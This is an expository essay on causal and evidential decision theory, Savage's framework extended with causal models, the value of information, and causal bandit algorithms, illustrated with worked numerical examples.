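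Some interventionists reply that a choice is genuine only if it is free of the other causes in the model, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. They conclude that the agent should ignore the possibility that she is not intervening, however likely it is. Hitchcock (1996) made the related suggestion that an agent should *pretend* that her act is free of causal influence. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, argues instead that in some versions of Newcomb's problem the agent should think she cannot intervene, and in others she should be uncertain whether she is intervening.

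According to Stern, Meek and Glymour's method has two gaps even when the agent is sure that she is intervening. The first arises when the agent has evidence about the effects of her own choice. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be born underweight. Smoking can cause this, and so can a genetic condition that is much more dangerous for the baby. Taking up smoking would help to explain the low weight. Even as an intervention, it would therefore be evidence against the genetic condition, though it could not change the baby's genes.

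The second gap is that the Markov condition is most plausible for objective chances, but the agent calculates with her own degrees of belief. Two tosses of a coin with an unknown bias do not influence each other, but someone who sees the first land heads should become more confident that the second will. In the same way, an agent's beliefs can connect her intervention to something it does not affect. Stern argues that both gaps would close if, just before a genuine choice, the agent had an equal chance of choosing each option, but he leaves open whether real choices are like that.

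Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, proposes a different solution, a variant of Lewis's theory that uses causal models. If an agent holds the probabilities of those models fixed, the theory allows her act to be correlated with things it does not affect. Schwarz at first thought this would let interventionists treat acts as ordinary events, but later wrote that Stern had shown it was not so simple.

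### In defence of the evidential rule

Evidential theorists can resist the conclusion that Susan should abstain by using the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. On this view, she should take account of what she knows about her own motives. Suppose the lesion leads people to smoke only by giving them a craving, and that everyone with the lesion has the craving and nobody else does. Susan can tell whether she has the craving. If she does, her risk of cancer is 50% whether or not she smokes, so Jeffrey's rule gives −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining. If she does not, smoking scores 10 and abstaining 0. Either way she smokes, as a causal theorist would advise. Conditioning on her craving removes the misleading correlation, as conditioning on hypertension did in the adjustment formula.

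The defence also works for Newcomb's problem if the predictor relies only on beliefs and desires that the agent can observe in herself. It fails if the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. Lewis objected that some agents do not know their own motives, and a decision theory should cover them too. Howard Sobel added that even when the evidential agent decides correctly, she does so for the wrong reason (both objections are in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

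Other evidential theorists defend one-boxing. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives their simplest argument, which is that one-boxers tend to end up rich and two-boxers poor, and it is better to be rich. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

Causal theorists accept the figures but reply that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. The one-boxers found more money in front of them, and each of them could have left with $1,000 more. This holds even if the predictor is infallible, since the million is already either in the box or not before the agent acts. Many causal theorists also accept that it would be rational to become a one-boxer beforehand if one could. In the causal model, setting the agent's disposition before the prediction affects what goes into the box, so do(one-boxing disposition)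 is worth 990,000 and do(two-boxing disposition) only 11,000. They hold that the disposition is worth acquiring even though the act it leads to is irrational. This will not satisfy someone who thinks that a rational disposition must lead to rational acts.

Causal theorists can object that an agent who follows Jeffrey's rule will sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose she could look inside the opaque box before choosing. She would then take both boxes whatever she saw, because her act would no longer be evidence about the contents. But before she looks, the fact that she will take both is evidence that the box is empty. She therefore expects $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she does not, and she would pay up to $979,000 not to look. A causal agent has no reason to pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen (2024) shows that only causal decision theory respects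 the value of information.

Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that we cannot tell which theory is right from our intuitions about familiar choices.

### Problems for the causal rule

Causal decision theory has difficult cases of its own. Gibbard and Harper discuss a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. Death works from an appointment book, which names a city based on reliable predictions of where the man will be. The man dies only if he is in that city at the appointed time. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo.

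Suppose the predictions are 90% accurate, survival is worth 1 and death is worth 0. If the man is sure he will go to Aleppo, he thinks there is a 90% chance that Death will be there. Going then has an expected value of 0.1 and staying 0.9, so he decides to stay. Once he is sure he will stay, the values reverse and he decides to go, so neither decision is stable.

One response uses ratifiability, which Jeffrey introduced and causal theorists adapted. An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility once the agent supposes that she has taken it. Two-boxing is ratifiable, but neither going to Damascus nor going to Aleppo is. But if the man can toss a coin that Death cannot predict, tossing it gives him a 50% chance of survival, and overriding the result would not improve his chances.

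Egan describes cases where the causal rule seems to lead to a plainly bad act. In one, Mary is considering whether to shoot Alfred. Shooting and hitting is worth 10 to her, shooting and missing −10, and not shooting 0. She is confident that she would hit. But she knows that a certain brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, and that most people who shoot have it.

For example, suppose that 20% of people in Mary's situation have the lesion. Of those, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Only 5% of the others shoot, and they hit 80% of the time. Before deciding, Mary gives herself a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of being someone who would hit, so shooting scores 6.4 − 3.6 = 2.8 by the causal rule. But 80% of those who shoot have the lesion, so given that she shoots, her chance of hitting is only 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, and shooting scores 1.6 − 8.4 = −6.8. Egan thinks it irrational for her to shoot.

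Egan offers another case for readers who are unsure about Mary. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Under causal decision theory, he should press it if he starts out confident that he is not a psychopath. Egan does not return to evidential decision theory, which gives the wrong answer for Susan, and admits that he has no other theory to offer.

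If Mary takes account of what her decision would reveal, neither shooting nor holding back is ratifiable. Only 5% of those who do not shoot have the lesion, so if she is sure that she will not shoot, she gives herself a 76% chance of hitting, and shooting scores 5.2. Frank Arntzenius and Joyce argue that a rational agent who keeps updating in this way may end up undecided between the options. Mary would reach that point when she thinks there is about a 43% chance that she will shoot, because shooting and holding back then both score zero. She may still regret whichever she does, which Arntzenius counts against her act but Joyce does not.

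Gallow and David Barnett propose that when no option is ratifiable, the agent should choose the one that comes closest to being ratifiable. If Mary shoots, she expects to have done 6.8 worse than by holding back, whereas if she holds back, she expects to have done only 5.2 worse than by shooting. Under their proposal she should therefore hold back, as Egan thinks she should. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an objection from Jack Spencer that the proposal sometimes forbids an option that the agent will take and that has the best prospects. The encyclopedia calls the problem of unstable decisions open.

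Other philosophers doubt that Egan's cases are counterexamples to causal decision theory. *Smokers and psychos* argues that if the theory is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about these cases too. This argument makes it harder to hold both that Susan should smoke and that Paul should not press the button.

In another kind of case, the agent bets on the causes of her own act. *Causal Decision Theory is false* offers her two bets on a proposition P:

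| | P is true | P is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

P is the proposition that the past causes her to take Bet 2. She cannot affect the past, and Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false, so by the causal rule she takes Bet 1. But if the past determines everything she does, P is certain to be false when she takes Bet 1, so she is certain to lose $1, whereas she would have been certain to win $1 if she had taken Bet 2.

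Some causal theorists defend Bet 1, while others amend the theory. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment accepts that Newcomb's problem favours causal decision theory and that determinism cases of this kind favour the evidential theory. Kment instead asks how likely a good outcome is in the possible worlds where the agent takes the option and every fact her decision does not causally affect stays as it actually is.

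## Whether a richer set of events answers the objection

A defender of classical theory can point out that Savage's formula has the same form as Lewis's. For Savage, a state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the decision. What each act would bring about is relevant. If the states include that information, the defender argues, the agent needs only the probabilities of the states and does not need a separate theory of causes.

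The walker with the diary is an easy case because Savage's formula weights both of her acts by the same 30% probability of rain. It cannot use the 5% in her diary, which is a probability *given* one of the acts. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not lead to the error either, as long as a lottery's stated odds are the odds of what will happen if the agent chooses it. Recovery from an illness is harder to treat as one of Savage's states, because it may depend on what the doctor does, and his states must not depend on the agent's acts.

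### Response types

To solve this, the defender describes each patient by her response type, which is what would happen to her under each available act. With two acts and two outcomes there are four types, which the doctor can use as Savage's states. The utilities below are again 1 for recovery, less 0.1 for the drug's side effects.

| | Always recovers | Helped | Harmed | Never recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
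| Treat | recovers (0.9) | recovers (0.9) | does not (−0.1) | does not (−0.1) |
| Do not treat | recovers (1) | does not (0) | recovers (1) | does not (0) |
| Probability in model A | 20% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Probability in model B | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The row for model A assumes that the drug harms nobody. The interventional probabilities are sums along a row:

- P(recovery | do(drug)) = P(always recovers) + P(helped)
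- P(recovery | do(no drug)) = P(always recovers) + P(harmed)

This gives 0.8 and 0.2 in model A, and 0.5 for both acts in model B, as before. Savage's formula therefore gives the doctor the same expected utilities as Pearl's rule, but without using the do-operator.

Models A and B were supposed to give every event the same probability but differ in which act is best. In both models, the same number of patients took the drug and the same number recovered. But the event "this patient is one whom the drug would help" has a probability of 60% in model A and zero in model B, so the models are no longer a counterexample to the classical rule.

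The doctor can even use ordinary probabilities to explain why the records are misleading in model B. In that model, 80% of the patients who took the drug are of the type that always recovers, compared with 20% of those who did not take it. P(recovery | drug) is high because this type is overrepresented among the patients who took the drug. Lewis and Skyrms's causal hypotheses play the same role in Newcomb's problem as the patient types do here.

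### Cause in Savage's terms

Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, go further and define causation itself using only Savage's acts, states and outcomes. In Savage's own example, the state is whether a sixth egg is rotten, and the cook can find out by breaking it into a saucer. Heckerman and Shachter also accept response types as states, even though nobody can observe them directly. A smoker who quits, for example, will never know whether she would have got cancer if she had continued.

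They define causes in three steps. An outcome is *unresponsive* to a decision if, in every state the agent considers possible, the outcome is the same whatever she decides. It is unresponsive *in states limited by* a variable Y if, in every possible state, any two acts that produce the same value of Y also produce the same outcome. The causes of an outcome, with respect to a decision, are then a set of variables that makes the outcome unresponsive in this limited sense and would no longer do so if any variable were removed.

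Suppose a doctor recommends a treatment or advises against it. The patient then takes it or doesn't, and recovers or doesn't. A state specifies which of these four combinations would follow each recommendation, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 states. In four of them, the patient does the same thing whatever the doctor recommends but recovers after only one of the recommendations. If the doctor rules out these four, taking the treatment counts as a cause of recovery with respect to her recommendation. If she thinks her advice alone might cure the patient, she can't rule out all four, and taking the treatment no longer counts as a cause on its own.

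Under this definition, a choice can be a cause of an outcome without changing its probability. Someone who bets on a fair coin has a 50% chance of winning whether she picks heads or tails, so winning is statistically independent of her bet. But however the coin lands, one bet wins and the other loses, so her bet is a cause of winning.

Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which decision we have in mind. According to Heckerman and Shachter, someone could believe that a person's sex is a cause of breast cancer with respect to changing the chromosomes at conception, but not with respect to surgery at birth. They consider this more precise than simply saying that sex causes breast cancer.

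They also think Pearl was wrong to treat interventions as a basic notion. Giving someone a large sum of stolen money makes her wealthy. If she knows where the money came from, the gift may also affect her happiness directly, so it is not an intervention on her wealth alone. We need some causal knowledge to recognise this.

A critic could say the same about Heckerman and Shachter's own definition, since the agent must already know which states are possible. In the example, the doctor had to know whether advice can cure people. Heckerman and Shachter assume people can easily answer such questions, and report that in their experience decision makers are comfortable doing so. Their definition shows that an agent can express causal beliefs in Savage's vocabulary, but it doesn't explain how she could acquire them.

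### Observed or set

The statistician Philip Dawid has developed another way to bring causal information into ordinary probabilities, which avoids response types. He adds a variable F that marks how a value came about. In the doctor's case, F has three settings: "idle", where patients take the drug or not as they normally would, "set to drug" and "set to no drug". The two models then differ in a conditional probability:

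| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(recovery \| drug, F = idle) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(recovery \| drug, F = set to drug) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

F needs no probability of its own, because it describes the circumstances in which the other probabilities hold. The doctor may use the records to guide treatment if recovery is independent of F once we know whether the patient took the drug. This condition holds in model A but not in model B.

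Dawid prefers this approach because an experiment can estimate every probability in the table, whereas even a perfect trial seldom shows exactly how many patients are of each type. A doctor who cares only about what actually happens to her patient does not need to know how many are of each type. Heckerman and Shachter similarly think the influence diagram, a graph of decisions and uncertain variables with their probabilities, is adequate for making decisions. They add more structure to answer counterfactual questions.

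But records of untouched patients contain only cases where F is idle. To fill in the second row of the table, the doctor needs either an experiment or an assumption about what stays the same when she starts setting the value herself.

### Causal beliefs derived from preferences

Several economists have tried to derive causal models from an agent's preferences, as Savage did with probabilities.

Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, imagines an agent who first chooses an intervention and then a bet on the variables she did not intervene on. Suppose our doctor values money linearly and can buy a bet that pays $1 if a patient recovers. In model B, she would pay up to 80 cents after learning that the patient chose to take the drug, but only up to 50 cents after making the patient take it. In model A, she would pay up to 80 cents in both cases. Schenone's own example is a bet on a man's earnings after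 he earns a college degree or after someone forces him to get one. Savage's theory covers bets that depend on what the agent observes, but it has no separate notation for bets placed after an intervention.

In Schenone's theory, one variable causes another if, with every other variable held fixed, intervening on the first changes how the agent bets on the second. In model B, once the doctor fixes the form of the illness, making the patient take the drug does not change what she would pay for a bet on recovery, so she does not regard the drug as a cause of recovery. Schenone also requires that, in the agent's beliefs, causes do not run in a circle. Each cause of a variable must carry information about it that its other causes do not. And if neither of two variables causes the other, learning one must tell the agent nothing more about the other once she knows the causes of both. An agent who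 meets these conditions acts as if she had one particular causal graph.

This assumes that the list of variables includes every common cause. Schenone says that an agent who suspects that one is missing can add a variable for an unknown factor. But the agent then has to form beliefs about it.

*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) starts from preferences among interventions, including conditional ones such as "if unemployment is high, cut the interest rate; otherwise do nothing". It derives from them a full set of structural equations, a probability distribution over the background variables, and a utility function. The derivation relies mainly on indifference between interventions. Suppose that, in given circumstances, a central banker is indifferent between raising the interest rate and raising it while also forcing unemployment to 6%. One explanation is that she thinks the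 higher rate would bring unemployment to 6% anyway, so forcing it there would change nothing.

She might instead not care about unemployment. Halpern and Piermont's axioms allow for this, but several causal models may then fit her preferences. Halpern and Piermont prove that her choices identify the model only if, for each intervention and each other variable, there is exactly one value she would be indifferent to adding. Another axiom requires her to be certain of the structural equations, so she can be uncertain only about the background.

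Halpern and Piermont's result supports the classical reply. Once the equations are fixed, the background variables serve as Savage's states, and each action assigns an outcome to every state, as an act does in his theory. But the equations determine which outcome an action assigns to each state.

Ellis and Thysen (2021), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, ask for less. They assume that an analyst can see how often an agent takes each action after looking at different sets of data. Their example is a doctor who may prescribe a drug that reduces amyloid plaque, a sign of Alzheimer's disease. The data also record tangles, another sign. In their simulated data, these shares of patients are healthy:

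| | With plaque | Without plaque |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tangles | 70% | 60% |
| Tangles | 30% | 20% |
| All patients | 40% | 50% |

If the doctor thinks plaque causes tangles, she relies on the bottom row and expects less plaque to mean better health. If she thinks tangles cause both plaque and poor health, she adjusts for tangles. Half the patients have them, so she predicts that 50% of patients would be healthy with plaque and 40% without it, and she expects the drug to do harm. A drug company that sees whether she prescribes can infer which she believes. In general, Ellis and Thysen recover the common causes an agent adjusts for and the shortest causal chains by which she thinks her action affects the outcome, but not necessarily the rest of her graph.

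*Subjective Causality* (Alexander and Gilboa, 2023) shares its title with Halpern and Piermont's paper but is a different project. It suggests that people see x as a cause of y only if x helps to explain y, for example by making a shorter description of y possible. Ellis and Thysen note that earlier work by Alexander and Gilboa does not explicitly relate this idea to choice.

These derivations show that causal beliefs can affect preferences in ways an observer could detect, but testing this on people is difficult. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no variables, and Schenone's agent can force each to either value or leave it alone. The agent then has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 interventions to consider, and a range of bets to rank after most of them. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) concludes that Schenone's method and Halpern and Piermont's require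 an impractical number of choices, while Ellis and Thysen's assumes that people make no mistakes in fitting a model to data.

Ambuehl and Huang (2025) avoided this problem by asking people directly for their interventional probabilities. They report that the answers were about three times closer to the best-fitting mixture of causal graphs than random answers would have been, though much of the variation remained unexplained.

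None of these methods can establish whether the agent's causal model is correct. A doctor who wrongly believes model A can have coherent preferences.

### Too many types and too little data

With k outcomes and n acts, there are kⁿ response types. If the doctor can choose among ten doses and the patient either recovers or doesn't, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 types.

This problem is less serious than it looks. To choose a dose, she needs only ten probabilities, one for recovery at each dose, even though each is a sum over 512 types. An agent who also cares about what would have happened under other acts may need more, but *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that such an agent's preferences can still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms if we define an outcome to include the results of every act. Causal assumptions can also reduce the number of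 types. If anyone who recovers at one dose would also recover at every higher dose, each type is determined by the lowest dose that works, if any, so only 11 types remain.

It is harder to justify the probabilities. Each group in the doctor's original records could contain two types:

| | Share of patients | Possible types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Took the drug, recovered | 40% | always recovers, helped |
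| Took the drug, did not recover | 10% | harmed, never recovers |
| Did not take it, recovered | 10% | always recovers, harmed |
| Did not take it, did not recover | 40% | helped, never recovers |

The drug might help nobody, or it might help 80% of patients. Treating everyone could lead to a recovery rate anywhere from 40% to 90%, and treating no one to a rate from 10% to 60%. A randomised trial would determine both recovery rates. If it found 80% with the drug and 20% without, the share of patients whom the drug helps could still be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

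Savage's theorem guarantees that a doctor whose preferences satisfy its axioms has a probability for each type, but it doesn't determine what those probabilities are. Two doctors can both satisfy the axioms even if one is certain of model A and the other of model B. The richer states let the doctors express their disagreement, but more records of the same kind would still not resolve it.

### Consequences the agent has not worked out

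An agent with the right probabilities may still lack something she needs. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, describe someone who wants to learn a secret number between 1 and 1,000. She thinks each number is equally likely, and learning the secret is worth $1,000,000 to her. The number is locked in a safe whose combination is 40 binary digits long. Someone offers to tell her the first 20 digits.

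In a standard calculation, information has value if it changes the agent's probabilities in a way that lets her choose better. The 20 digits leave every number with the same probability of 0.001, so they seem worthless. Halpern and Pass say this remains true even if she includes the possible combinations among her events. Yet the digits would reduce the combinations she has to try from about a trillion (2⁴⁰) to about a million (2²⁰).

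The calculation goes wrong because it leaves out the time it takes to open the safe. Suppose she has time for 2²⁰ attempts. Without the digits, her chance of success is about one in a million, so the search is worth about 95 cents. With the digits, she is certain to succeed, so the search is worth $1,000,000. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) likewise finds that the standard definition gives the digits a positive value once the model includes computation. A defender of classical theory can therefore answer this case by describing the acts as searches of limited length.

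Mathematical questions are harder for the defender. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) consider a player who sees a large odd number and has to say whether it is prime. She wins $2 if she is right and loses $1,000 if she is wrong, or she can give up and take $1. In standard game theory, computation doesn't reduce her payoff, so her best choice is to work out the answer however large the number is, although most people would give up on a very large one.

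Whether the number is prime is a matter of mathematics, so ordinary probability theory gives the true answer probability 1 and the false one 0. It therefore cannot represent her doubts, even though it seems natural to say that she should answer only if she is more than 99.9% sure.

Halpern and Pass let the agent choose among computer programs, with a utility that depends on both the answer and the computation needed to reach it. The states specify how long each program takes and whether its answer is right, and they include "impossible" ones in which a composite number is prime. This extends the strategy of adding events, but it requires states that contradict mathematics. Halpern and Pass also say that the player's utility does not reflect the computation needed to work out which program is best, so their theory still leaves some computation out.

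An agent with a causal model has the same difficulty. A complete set of structural equations determines the effect of every intervention, but she may be unable to solve them before she has to act.

### Events the agent has not foreseen

Savage's agent also has to think of every relevant state in advance. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed a rule for what she should do when she discovers she has missed some. They construct states from acts and outcomes, as with response types, so discovering a new act or outcome changes the set of states.

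Suppose the doctor accepts model A, with 20% of patients always recovering, 60% helped and 20% never recovering. She then learns that patients can have a severe allergic reaction, an outcome she had never considered. Two acts and three outcomes give nine types, five of them new. Karni and Vierø's rule lets her move probability from the old types to the new ones, as long as the old types stay in the same proportions. If she gives the new types 10% in total, the old ones fall to 18%, 54% and 18%. Karni and Vierø call this "reverse Bayesianism". The doctor keeps the old proportions when she adds possibilities, just as an ordinary Bayesian keeps the proportions among the remaining possibilities when she rules some out. The rule does not determine how much probability the new types should get.

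Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) object that becoming aware of a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. For example, suppose the doctor has never thought of a hidden common cause. She believes that either the drug works, or it is useless and the pattern in her records arose by chance. With so many patients, chance is very unlikely, so she thinks it a thousand times more likely that the drug works. Then a colleague suggests that perhaps only patients with the mild form can keep the drug down. She should now take the possibility that the drug is useless much more seriously.

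Karni and Vierø's rule can still hold in this example if we describe the old possibilities narrowly enough. "The drug works" may still be a thousand times more likely than "the drug is useless and the pattern arose by chance", while "the drug is useless and the pattern has a hidden cause" is a new possibility. But her decision depends on the odds that the drug is useless for any reason. Those odds have changed, and the rule does not determine by how much.

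### What remains of the objection

Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues' theorem counts against the broadest version of their claim. To prove it, they treat choice in a causal environment as a special case of decision under uncertainty and apply Savage's theorem. They could not do this if Savage's framework could not represent causal information.

Their objection does hold for an agent who considers only events that someone could record without interfering, such as whether a patient took the drug and whether she recovered. Such an agent cannot tell model A from model B. A classical agent with richer states can, but only because her probabilities for those states already contain causal beliefs. Savage's axioms require only that those beliefs be coherent. Passive records may never show whether they are correct, and the doctor still has to decide whether to treat her patient in the meantime.

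## Choosing when the causal model is unknown

A doctor may have to decide whether to treat a patient without knowing which of two causal models is true, one in which the drug works or one in which it does nothing. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues propose that she work out what each act would cause under every causal model she considers possible, then average the results, weighting each by how strongly she believes in the model.

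### The causal decision problem

An uncertain environment consists of the available acts, their possible consequences, and the uncertain events that influence which consequence follows. A causal environment adds a causal graph with probabilities, whose variables correspond to those events. A causal decision problem adds the agent's preferences.

One variable in the graph stands for the agent's act and another for the outcome. When she chooses, she forces the first variable to a value, and the model then determines how likely each outcome is. She knows that some causal model relates her act to the outcome in this way, but she may not know which one.

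If she does know the model, she can use Pearl's rule and rank each act a by

U(a) = P(c₁ | do(a))u(c₁) + P(c₂ | do(a))u(c₂) + …

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the possible outcomes. Pearl took the utilities as given and thought the rule was common sense. If she doesn't know the model, she first averages the interventional probabilities over the candidate models g₁, g₂ and so on:

P*(c | do(a)) = P(g₁)P₁(c | do(a)) + P(g₂)P₂(c | do(a)) + …

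Here P(g₁) is her degree of belief in model g₁, and P₁ gives the probabilities within that model. She then uses P* in place of P in Pearl's rule. If she is certain of one model, the average has only one term and the rule reduces to Pearl's.

Let p be the doctor's degree of belief in model A, and suppose she gives the rest to model B. Treating is worth 0.7 under A and 0.4 under B, and not treating is worth 0.2 and 0.5, so the averages are

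- treat: 0.7p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.3p
- do not treat: 0.2p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.3p

She should treat if p is greater than 1/6. For example, if she thinks the drug is four times as likely to be useless as to work, p is 0.2 and treating is still better, at 0.46 compared with 0.44. The threshold is low because treating gains 0.5 if the drug works and loses only 0.1 if it doesn't.

### What the theorem proves

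Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues' theorem says that an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms if and only if there are a utility function and a probability distribution over some family of causal models such that she ranks acts in this way. The proof starts by applying Savage's theorem, which provides the utilities and a probability for each event. It then divides each event according to which causal model is true:

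P(outcome) = P(outcome | g₁)P(g₁) + P(outcome | g₂)P(g₂) + …

This is the law of total probability. The last step is to replace P(outcome | g) with the probability of the outcome under do(a) in model g.

Savage's axioms do not justify that step, so in the longer version of their paper, Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues add the axiom that choosing in a causal decision problem means intervening on a variable of the true model. Without it, the doctor could use P(recovery | drug), which is 0.8 in both models, and treat no matter what she believed about the drug, and her preferences could still satisfy Savage's axioms. The new axiom rules out this way of choosing, but it also assumes an answer to a disputed question in Newcomb's problem, whether a choice is an intervention. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues say they do not want to enter the debate between causal and evidential decision theory.

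They call their result a causal extension of Savage's theorem, but "application" would be more accurate, since most of the result follows from Savage's theorem and the causal content comes from the added axiom. The formula has the same form as Lewis's, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses, but it adds an explicit method of calculation. The agent can use a graph and its probabilities to compute what an act would cause, whereas Lewis leaves her to judge how outcomes depend on her act.

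The theorem shows that a suitable distribution over models exists, but not that it is unique. Suppose p is 1/2, so the doctor's averaged chance of recovery is 0.65 with the drug and 0.35 without it. A colleague is certain of a third model, C, in which a random hidden trait makes the drug work as in model A for half of patients and do nothing, as in model B, for the other half. Model C fits the same records and gives the same chances of recovery. The two doctors will therefore agree on whether to treat, however bad the side effects are, although only the colleague is certain how the drug works.

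Preferences among a finite list of acts reveal even less than this. For any consistent ranking, we can invent a single causal model in which higher-ranked acts have a higher chance of the best outcome. To learn more about the agent's beliefs, we need to know how she would choose among other options, including bets. Savage's probabilities are unique, so if the doctor can bet on whether model A is true, her preferences do determine p. She would pay up to 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if A is true, while her colleague would pay nothing. But somebody would have to run an experiment to settle the bet. Schenone, as well as Halpern and Piermont, place conditions on preferences about interventions that can also single out one graph or model.

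The agent has a practical reason to keep her beliefs about models separate from their average. Vonk and colleagues point out that a causal model, once learned, does not depend on the agent's preferences and can be useful in similar settings. Suppose the doctor moves to a clinic where 80% of patients have the mild form of the illness. Under model B, 80% of them would recover with or without the drug, while the figures under model A would stay the same. With p still at 1/2, her averaged chances of recovery become 0.8 with the drug and 0.5 without it, which she could not have worked out from the earlier averages of 0.65 and 0.35 alone.

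The theorem assumes that there are finitely many acts and outcomes and that the agent can act on only one variable, so it does not help her decide *which* variable to act on. It also assumes that intervening leaves the other causal mechanisms unchanged and that the model includes every relevant cause. Model B therefore qualifies only if the form of the illness is one of its variables, even though the records don't include it.

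Interpreting P(g) as the probability that g is true also assumes that one of the candidate models is true. *Decision-making under model misspecification* notes that this interpretation fails if all of them may be wrong, and suggests reading P(g) as the agent's degree of belief that g is the best approximation to the truth. The doctor could then give model A a probability of 0.5 even if she doubted that exactly 80% of treated patients would recover.

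### What an experiment is worth

By Bayes' theorem, new data change the doctor's odds between the two models in proportion to how likely each model made the data:

new odds of A to B = old odds × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

Records of patients observed without intervention are equally likely under both models, so they never change p. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* states more generally that outcomes reveal the underlying state only if different states lead to different outcomes. Models A and B meet this condition only when the doctor decides who takes the drug.

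If p is 1/2, she treats and expects 0.55. If she could learn the true model first, she would treat under A and expect 0.7, or not treat under B and expect 0.5, for an average of 0.6. The information is therefore worth 0.05 per patient. Its value would be highest, about 0.083, if p were 1/6, where she is indifferent between the two acts. Her colleague who is certain of model C would see no value in the information, which is one way to distinguish the two of them.

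A small experiment can be worth nothing even if it changes her beliefs. Suppose she gives the drug to one patient and makes sure he keeps it down. If he recovers, p rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. If he doesn't, p falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. Both figures are above 1/6, so she would treat the next patient either way. If two treated patients in a row fail to recover, p falls to about 14% and she should stop.

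In this example she can learn without giving anything up, because she already judges treating to be the better act and its results help to distinguish A from B. Often, learning conflicts with choosing the act that seems best. If she knew that half of patients recover with the drug but not how many recover without it, she could learn something useful only by withholding it from some of them.

### Causal bandits

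Computer scientists study this conflict with the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms" with unknown average rewards. She wants to choose the arm that seems best, but she also needs to try the others in case one is better. In the standard version, she learns nothing about the other arms from the result of one.

*Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) treats each arm as an intervention on a causal model whose graph the agent knows. The paper's example is a farmer whose crop depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture. Each season she can control at most one of them, for instance by using heat lamps or irrigation. The others vary with the weather, and she observes them along with the harvest.

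If these factors vary independently and share no hidden cause with the harvest, a season that happens to be wet is as informative about irrigation as a season in which the farmer irrigates. Unlike the doctor, she can learn the effects of her acts by watching, because she already knows the graph. Lattimore and colleagues' algorithm therefore only observes for the first half of its rounds. It divides the second half among interventions that set a factor to a value it seldom takes naturally, because observation provides little evidence about those values.

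An algorithm's *simple regret* is the difference between the expected reward of the best intervention and that of the one it finally recommends. With N two-valued factors and T rounds, the worst-case regret is roughly proportional to √(m/T), compared with at least √(N/T) for algorithms that ignore the causal structure. The number m roughly counts the factors that rarely take one of their two values. Precisely, it is the smallest whole number, starting from 2, such that no more than m factors have a value that occurs with probability below 1/m. If 48 of 50 factors take each value half the time and the other two never vary without intervention, m is 2. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is then five times smaller, and an algorithm that ignores the causal structure would need 25 times as many rounds to match it.

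In simulations, the causal algorithms had lower regret than a standard one when m was small. They lost this advantage as m approached N, because they did not use earlier rewards to focus on promising interventions. For graphs more complicated than the farmer's, Lattimore and colleagues' method also requires the agent to know how each intervention affects the direct causes of the reward.

### Where to intervene

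An agent who can act on several variables also has to decide which ones to leave alone. *Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) showed that controlling every variable can give a worse result than controlling only some.

A medical example can illustrate one of their models. Suppose an illness has two equally common forms, and a different drug cures each. Nobody can observe the form, but it affects patients' sense of taste so that they can tolerate only the drug they need. If the doctor leaves both drugs on the table, every patient takes the right one and recovers. If she intervenes and chooses the drug herself, only half recover, because the drug each patient gets no longer depends on the form of the illness.

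Lee and Bareinboim's method uses the causal graph to find every set of variables that might be worth acting on. They call a set *minimal* if no smaller part of it is guaranteed to achieve the same result. A minimal set is *possibly optimal* if, in at least one model with that graph, acting on it is better than acting on any other minimal set. To find one such set, they:

1. start with the reward and consider only variables that can affect it
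2. add any variable that shares a hidden cause with one already included, and everything downstream of it
3. repeat until there is nothing to add, then take the direct causes that lie just outside this group.

In the example, the form of the illness affects both taste and recovery, so taste joins the group, followed by the drug. No direct causes remain outside the group, so acting on nothing may be best. To find the other sets, the algorithm repeats the procedure after cutting the arrows into one or more variables. Cutting the arrow into the drug leaves recovery alone in the group, with the drug just outside, so choosing the drug may also be best. Changing the patient's sense of taste is never worth testing. Lee and Bareinboim proved that their algorithm finds all the possibly optimal sets and no others. If the reward shares no hidden cause with anything that affects it, the only possibly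 optimal set is the set of the reward's direct causes.

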